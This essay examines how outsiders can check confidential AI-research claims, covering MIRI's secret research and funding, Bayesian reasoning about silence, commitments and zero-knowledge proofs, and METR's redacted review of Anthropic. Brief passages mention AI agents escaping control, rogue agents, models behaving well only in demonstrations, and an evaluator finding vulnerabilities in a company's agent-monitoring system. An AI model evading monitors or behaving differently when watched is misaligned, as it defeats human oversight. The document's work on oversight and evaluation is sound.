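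In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years, two and a half times the previous rate. It made the grant sooner than planned, largely because one machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction and praised it very highly. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's research.

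The result that persuaded the expert had been reviewed only by Dewey and Christiano in 2016. The outside academics did not see it then because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked for it to be kept confidential temporarily. If an outside expert had reviewed it a year earlier, the first grant might have been larger.

Open Philanthropy's advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now found the claim that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" much more convincing. It had also made more grants on AI risk by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

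How much should one enthusiastic expert count for? That depends on how many experts the funder had approached. Suppose, for illustration, that any given expert has a 10% chance of loving a result that is in fact unimportant. If the funder asks one expert and gets high praise, that is quite informative. If it asks eight, the chance that at least one of them will love the unimportant result is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

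Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked. It said that it would not usually make such a large grant based on one review, but that this review mattered because it added to the existing case for MIRI.

After the 2016 review, the critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review would be no more favourable. The critic lost when the funder reversed its view, and the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request. The critic took some comfort in thinking that MIRI must be doing better than it had seemed. But the bet was about the funder's opinion of the research, which is often the most that outsiders can check.

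### Larger grants for unpublished research

MIRI announced its secrecy policy in November 2018. Its largest funder then gave it more money.

| Date | Grant | Period | Amount per year | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million | Technical review, plus MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million | An expert's praise for logical induction |
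| February 2019 | $2.65 million | 2 years | $1.33 million | Combined judgement of a committee |
| April 2020 | $7.70 million | 2 years | $3.85 million | Combined judgement of the same committee |

The 2019 grant was smaller in total than the 2017 grant, but for a time MIRI received money from both. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), Open Philanthropy explains that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and let its committee set the amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020. It did not mention a new technical review either time, though in 2016 it had expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. It had also said in 2016 that to continue its support it would probably need a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case for the research, or impressive results of some other kind. Secrecy was unlikely to make the research easier to evaluate.

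Outsiders cannot tell from the size of the 2020 grant alone why the funder increased its support. The funder may have had more money to give or become more worried about AI, or the committee's members may have weighed the old arguments differently. Some members may also have known things about the research that they could not discuss, but the funder's stated reasons do not support reading the grant as a sign that it had seen something promising in private.

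MIRI had expected secrecy to make fundraising harder. According to MIRI (2020), the new grant and the second half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its predicted budget. In 2016 the same funder's $500,000 had been 20% to 24% of what MIRI expected to receive. Total funding did not fall, but MIRI came to depend much more on one funder. Secrecy would be expected to have roughly this effect, because a large funder can have long private conversations with an organisation's leaders that are not available to someone giving $1,000.

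### The small donor's dilemma

One such donor, who worked in finance, published a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations, reading what each had produced and comparing it with its budget. This method no longer worked for MIRI in 2018, because MIRI had published almost nothing that year apart from a few explanatory essays and some joint papers. It expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

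The donor saw good reasons for secrecy, since some research might be dangerous to publish but still need to be done. But a reader of MIRI's website could not have told whether that was why it lacked publications. The researchers might instead have failed to produce anything worth publishing, enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or done something wrong that they wanted to hide.

Donors who fund anyone who says that the work is important and has to be secret will therefore attract charlatans, but if they refuse, they reward researchers for publishing dangerous ideas to get funding. The donor considered some solutions, such as relying on large donors who had seen the research, but did not know whether MIRI was using any of them.

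The donor had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends on the staff, and had given it money for many years because they thought its work groundbreaking. They thanked MIRI for spending time trying to explain what it was doing, but decided that they could not give in good faith that year. Secrecy was one reason, and MIRI's large budget and reserves also counted against a donation.

One reader who disliked the policy for other reasons doubted that the risk of abuse was serious, and expected MIRI's researchers to work much as before. People who had known MIRI for years had some basis for this belief, but their evidence predated the policy. The longer an organisation stays secret, the less outsiders can learn about its present work from its old publications. Its staff may change, and even honest, talented people can spend years on a mistaken idea if nobody outside can point out the mistake.

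### Silence and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a donor's mind. Let p be the donor's initial estimate that the research is valuable. Let a be the chance of seeing the evidence if the research is valuable, and b the chance of seeing it if the research is not. The new estimate is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

The figures below are invented for illustration. In each case the donor starts with an estimate of 10%.

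| What the donor learns | Chance if the work is valuable (a) | Chance if it is not (b) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation that decides case by case has published nothing | 90% | 60% | about 14% |
| An organisation that keeps everything secret has published nothing | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| An independent reviewer approves of the work | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| A reviewer whom the organisation chose approves of the work | 70% | 50% | about 13% |

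In the first row, silence is 1.5 times as likely when the work is valuable (90%) as when it is not (60%), because powerful ideas are the most worth hiding. Even on this generous assumption, the donor's estimate rises only from 10% to about 14% (0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14). For most organisations, silence should instead lower the estimate, because a research group that normally publishes its successes is more likely to be silent when it has none. If silence has a 40% chance when the work is valuable and an 80% chance when it is not, the estimate falls from 10% to about 5%.

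An organisation with a blanket policy of publishing nothing will be silent whatever it finds, so another year of silence should not make a donor more hopeful or more suspicious. SSI's promise to release nothing before superintelligence has nearly the same effect. The decision to adopt such a policy can still be informative, since the leaders might have found something dangerous or might be tired of criticism. But a donor should count that evidence only once, when the organisation announces the policy.

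MIRI's policy allowed exceptions, so silence suggested that MIRI had found few results it thought both safe and useful to release. This is weak evidence against the research, because the policy was meant to hold back anything doubtful.

The bottom two rows differ only in how often the reviewer approves of work that isn't valuable. A reviewer chosen by the organisation may share its assumptions, may be a friend, or may have been asked only after others didn't approve. In this example, such a reviewer approves of work that isn't valuable half the time, so approval raises the estimate only from 10% to about 13%. Approval from an independent reviewer nearly triples the original 10%. An independent reviewer would disapprove of valuable work 30% of the time and of other work 80% of the time, so disapproval would cut the estimate from 10% to 4%.

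In the same terms, MIRI's claim that the 2016 reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the research was good means that a and b were about equal, so the funder should have stayed at its initial estimate. Open Philanthropy evidently thought that good research had a better chance of impressing them. Dewey and Christiano, who reviewed the confidential result, fall somewhere between the two kinds of reviewer in the table because they worked for or advised the funder but knew MIRI well.

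A grant can be worth making even when the estimated chance of success is low. If a funder thinks success would be worth $100 million to the world and MIRI asks for $4 million, a 10% chance of success has an expected value of $10 million, so the funder should pay. It should also pay at 13% or 28%, which makes reviewing the research less urgent. For a donor choosing between MIRI and several other charities, the difference between 10% and 28% could easily decide where the money goes. This may partly explain why Open Philanthropy increased its support after secrecy began while the small donor stopped giving.

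But the large funder's reasoning has a weakness that Karnofsky would have recognised in 2012. The funder needs a basis for its 10% figure, and under a blanket confidentiality policy that figure stays the same for as long as the organisation keeps quiet, even if the research is going badly.

### What became of the secret research

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the research it had begun in 2017, but also disappointment at the concrete results so far. In April 2020 it announced its largest grant. In December 2020 MIRI (2020) told its supporters that the main project had "largely failed".

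Soares meant only the search for an alternative to gradient descent. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares and some of their colleagues still had some hope in the underlying theory. A few people tried to rescue the research, while others moved to new projects or left MIRI.

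This assessment covered only part of MIRI's secret work. MIRI had many other research programmes, most of them also secret by default, and did not report how all of them had gone. It did publish some work in 2020, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (a new mathematical description of agency) and work by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research overall, so outsiders could not use it as a sample of the rest.

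MIRI's admission of failure is more believable than a claim of success would have been, because it was embarrassing and came just after a record grant. It counts against the suspicion that MIRI was using secrecy to hide failure indefinitely. MIRI also postponed its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans, which a charlatan would not have done. But MIRI would have struggled to explain the departures and the change of direction without admitting something.

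The report of "steady progress" a year earlier looks worse in retrospect. It may have been honest, since researchers can make steady progress on an approach that eventually fails. But it shows how little a donor can learn from an organisation's own description of secret work, even when the organisation is candid about its disappointments.

One failure is weak evidence of whether the research was worth funding. A donor who had put the chance of success at 28% would still have expected failure 72% of the time, while a sceptic who had put it at 10% would have expected failure 90% of the time. Failure was only 1.25 times as likely on the sceptic's view (0.90 ÷ 0.72), which is far too small a difference to show who was right.

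Outsiders also cannot tell from the project's failure whether secrecy was to blame. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. Other researchers might have been able to tell, but MIRI did not publish the technical details they needed. With those details, they might also have found a flaw in the theory in 2018 and saved MIRI two years, or they might have misunderstood it, as MIRI thought the reviewers had in 2016.

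MIRI's account of its change of course suggests that more feedback would have helped. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved to rural areas to live and work together in small groups. They found that they got feedback on their ideas faster and ran more experiments on the most important questions. MIRI described the decision to turn away from the 2017 research as the biggest change of direction to result from this arrangement. However, all of this feedback came from colleagues, and outside donors had no way to know the research was in trouble until MIRI announced it.

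## How can confidential claims be checked without being published?

MIRI could have let outsiders see that its research was in trouble without publishing it. For example, it could have shown the theory to a critic who promised to keep it secret, or sealed a forecast of its progress and opened it two years later. These and other ways of supporting a confidential claim differ in what they prove and who can rely on the proof.

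### Reviewers and demonstrations

An organisation can ask a reviewer whom outsiders trust to read the secret work. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions reasonable on balance. Readers who trust METR therefore know that someone outside the company has seen what is missing, but other readers learn almost nothing. METR also warned that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

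A reviewer's approval is more informative if the reviewer sometimes disapproves. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the level of detail in its questions. However, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to withhold it.

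A demonstration can prove a result without revealing the method, so others have to take much less on trust. In 1535 the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other 30 problems. All of Fior's required solving a cubic equation, and Tartaglia solved every one without telling anyone how. Anybody could check his answers by putting them back into the equations.

His demonstration was convincing partly because a rival chose the problems. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task only 5% of the time, and the company runs it 60 times and shows the public the best attempt. The company has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of getting at least one success to show.

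Cryptographers have a stricter kind of demonstration, the zero-knowledge proof. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore convince him that the balls differ, but he doesn't learn the colour of either one.

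SSI could use a demonstration to prove that it has a capable model. MIRI would have found it much harder to prove its results, because it was looking for understanding, and nobody knows how to state "this research will make AI safer" as precisely as "these balls differ". Also, an AI that behaves well in a demonstration may behave badly afterwards.

### Sealing a claim and opening it later

An organisation can prove that it knew something by a certain date with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope.

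1. The organisation writes down its claim, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*.
2. It puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short fingerprint, *h* = H(*r*, *m*).
3. It publishes *h* where other people will keep a dated copy.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes *r* and *m*.
5. Anyone can then compute H(*r*, *m*) and check that the result is *h*.

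Changing a single comma in *m* would change the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the claim were just "yes" or "no", an outsider could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched.

The method proves that the text existed by that date, but not that the text is true or that the organisation sealed nothing else. Someone who wanted to appear to have predicted the answers to ten yes-or-no questions could seal all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers and open only the correct one. Readers therefore need to know how many claims an organisation has sealed, and it should promise to open them all.

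Commitments would suit the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. Both companies withheld the discovery dates. If each had published a fingerprint every week, whether or not it had found anything, it could later prove how promptly it told the government. Rivals would learn nothing from the fingerprints in the meantime.

Delayed publication lets outsiders check the work as well as the date, but they may have to wait a long time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of the encryption method now called RSA. Three researchers at MIT published it independently in 1977, and GCHQ revealed Cocks's work only in 1997. Mathematicians could see at once that his method worked, but they had to trust the agency's own papers for the date. Delayed publication also doesn't help people who have to decide before the work appears,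 such as a donor choosing in 2018 whether to fund MIRI when the relevant paper was due in 2020.

### METR inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check of a frontier developer's confidential claims in 2026 combined two further methods, an embedded evaluator and a redacted report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 working days of staff time, compared with at most 18 for the investigation of OpenAI's rogue agents.

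METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes figures on both main stages of training, the computing power each used, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also includes forecasts for a future model and analyses of how much AI speeds up the staff.

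Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR relied on records that Anthropic had made, though it could question the people who made them.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
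| Pace on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR's access to newer, unreleased models mattered to the result. Those models' scores make it much harder to believe that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from the released models alone.

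Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators write that they could freely share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts.

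Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is plausible for algorithms, and the same redactions would both prevent harm and protect Anthropic's competitive edge. It is less convincing for forecasts, from which rivals would learn how fast Anthropic expects to move but not how to keep up.

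Evaluators do not always have to accept redactions on this scale. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and said that no company had held back anything important to the report's conclusions beyond what was noted in the text. But the study was about agents escaping control, which involves fewer trade secrets than training a better model.

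### Reading around the redactions

Readers who see only the public version can follow the benchmark analysis, which supports a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. To narrow that range to "about 2", they have to trust METR, which said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR had already taken the redacted evidence into account when it arrived at "about 2", so a reader who raises the estimate because so much is missing counts that evidence twice. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. It may have, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous.

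Ajeya Cotra shows how much a careful reader can build on the public version. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this project or see the unredacted text. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace and works backwards. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if computing power has not grown faster, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up:

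2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates that Anthropic's researchers do roughly ten ordinary days' work each day. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but this came from informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR called it very loose evidence. Squaring also magnifies errors, so the top of Cotra's range is 1.5 times the bottom for algorithms but 2.25 times for labour.

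### The August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

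The public statement may well have been true, but it gave readers a misleading impression. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

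An ordinary reader could not have discovered any of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's comparison is the best available test of that presumption, at least for the section on automated research. METR found that Anthropic had played down a close call. That is much less serious than concealing a disaster, but it is still a good reason to want a second reader.

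### Payment, access and the right to publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need any company's money. It does accept access and free use of models from the companies it assesses.

An evaluator's dependence on access matters more, because a company can withdraw access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might lead a company to do so. The record so far is encouraging. Anthropic gave METR unprecedented access in August, three months after METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report. But this does not show how a company would treat an evaluator who said the company should stop training.

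Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small group of people. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who did not have the conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR's most valuable right was to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Otherwise Anthropic could have removed most of the best evidence without readers knowing. Better terms would let a third party settle disputes over redactions, or would set a date for releasing the full text. Leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so October's training methods will probably be of little use to rivals in two years. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report now.

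Giving a reviewer access to secrets creates another place from which they can be stolen. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### How embedded is an embedded evaluator?

Amodei wrote at the end of November that Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators it had promised. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic give an idea of the access such evaluators can have. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and decided what evidence METR could publish. An employee might see more than METR did but could publish far less.

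Evaluators inside a company can also test its controls directly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. No reviewer could have found them from a written description of the system. Whistleblowers still matter because even evaluators inside a company can miss what nobody shows them.

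### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower can reveal that a reviewer saw incomplete records or that a public statement was false. But this works only if someone knows the facts, recognises the problem and dares to report it.

Staff can face financial pressure not to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose argument about a soft takeoff came up earlier, left that year and refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

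California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, but the law does not give them a general right to go to the press, so the public may never hear about a justified complaint.

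### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses systemic risk, but its duties generally apply only to developers that offer their models in the EU.

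| Organisation | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trains no large model, like MIRI | No duties | No duties |
| Frontier developer with little revenue | Basic report with each new frontier model; reports of critical safety incidents to the state | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer, like Anthropic | Also a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | The same |

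Much of this information goes to officials but not to the public. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, give the European AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk, but publish at most summaries. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

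SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

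Disclosure rules based on computing power leave some gaps. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If California counts operations the same way, the law does not require Anthropic to report on each of those models, even though some of them advanced the frontier. If SSI trained a very capable system but had little revenue and did not release it, SSI would have to disclose almost nothing to the public. MIRI must file the yearly financial return that American charities publish, which shows donors what it spent and what it paid its leaders, but not whether its research is working.

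### A prospectus as evidence

Anthropic's stock market listing brought it under much stricter rules. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and can recover losses up to the price they paid. For an offering as large as Anthropic's, the theoretical maximum liability was therefore tens of billions of dollars, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

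Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* how the wording of Anthropic's filing changed quickly in the weeks before the sale. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessments, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than the ones it already had.

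Legal liability may explain the first of these changes, since American courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. METR's findings may have prompted the last change, but Anthropic has not said so. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, so it may have become public more because of investors' lawyers than because of the company's safety policy.

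The filing is better evidence of what Anthropic believed than of whether it was right. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy. Disclosing too many risks also does a company little harm. This disclosure may even have attracted investors, because Mowshowitz reads the filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. A decision based on expectations also depends on forecasts, which Anthropic had redacted from METR's report. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

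### Plans are harder to check

All these methods work better for capabilities and results than for intentions. A benchmark score is a past result, so a reviewer can look it up, and a hash can show that the record hasn't changed since it was hashed. A company can also hash a plan, but that proves only that someone wrote it down. The company might not intend to follow the plan, or might later change its mind.

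Securities law punishes companies for misstating what they intend but not for changing their minds later, so it does not solve this problem. In October Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed a training run. The change was towards caution, but a change in the other direction would have been just as legal.

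How a company uses its resources is better evidence of its priorities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Intentions can change at any time, so evaluators would have to keep checking them. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, a month before Amodei announced the six-week training delay, so its assessment cannot show whether Anthropic had planned to train a model during that time. An evaluator with access to the training schedule from before the decision could check this quickly.
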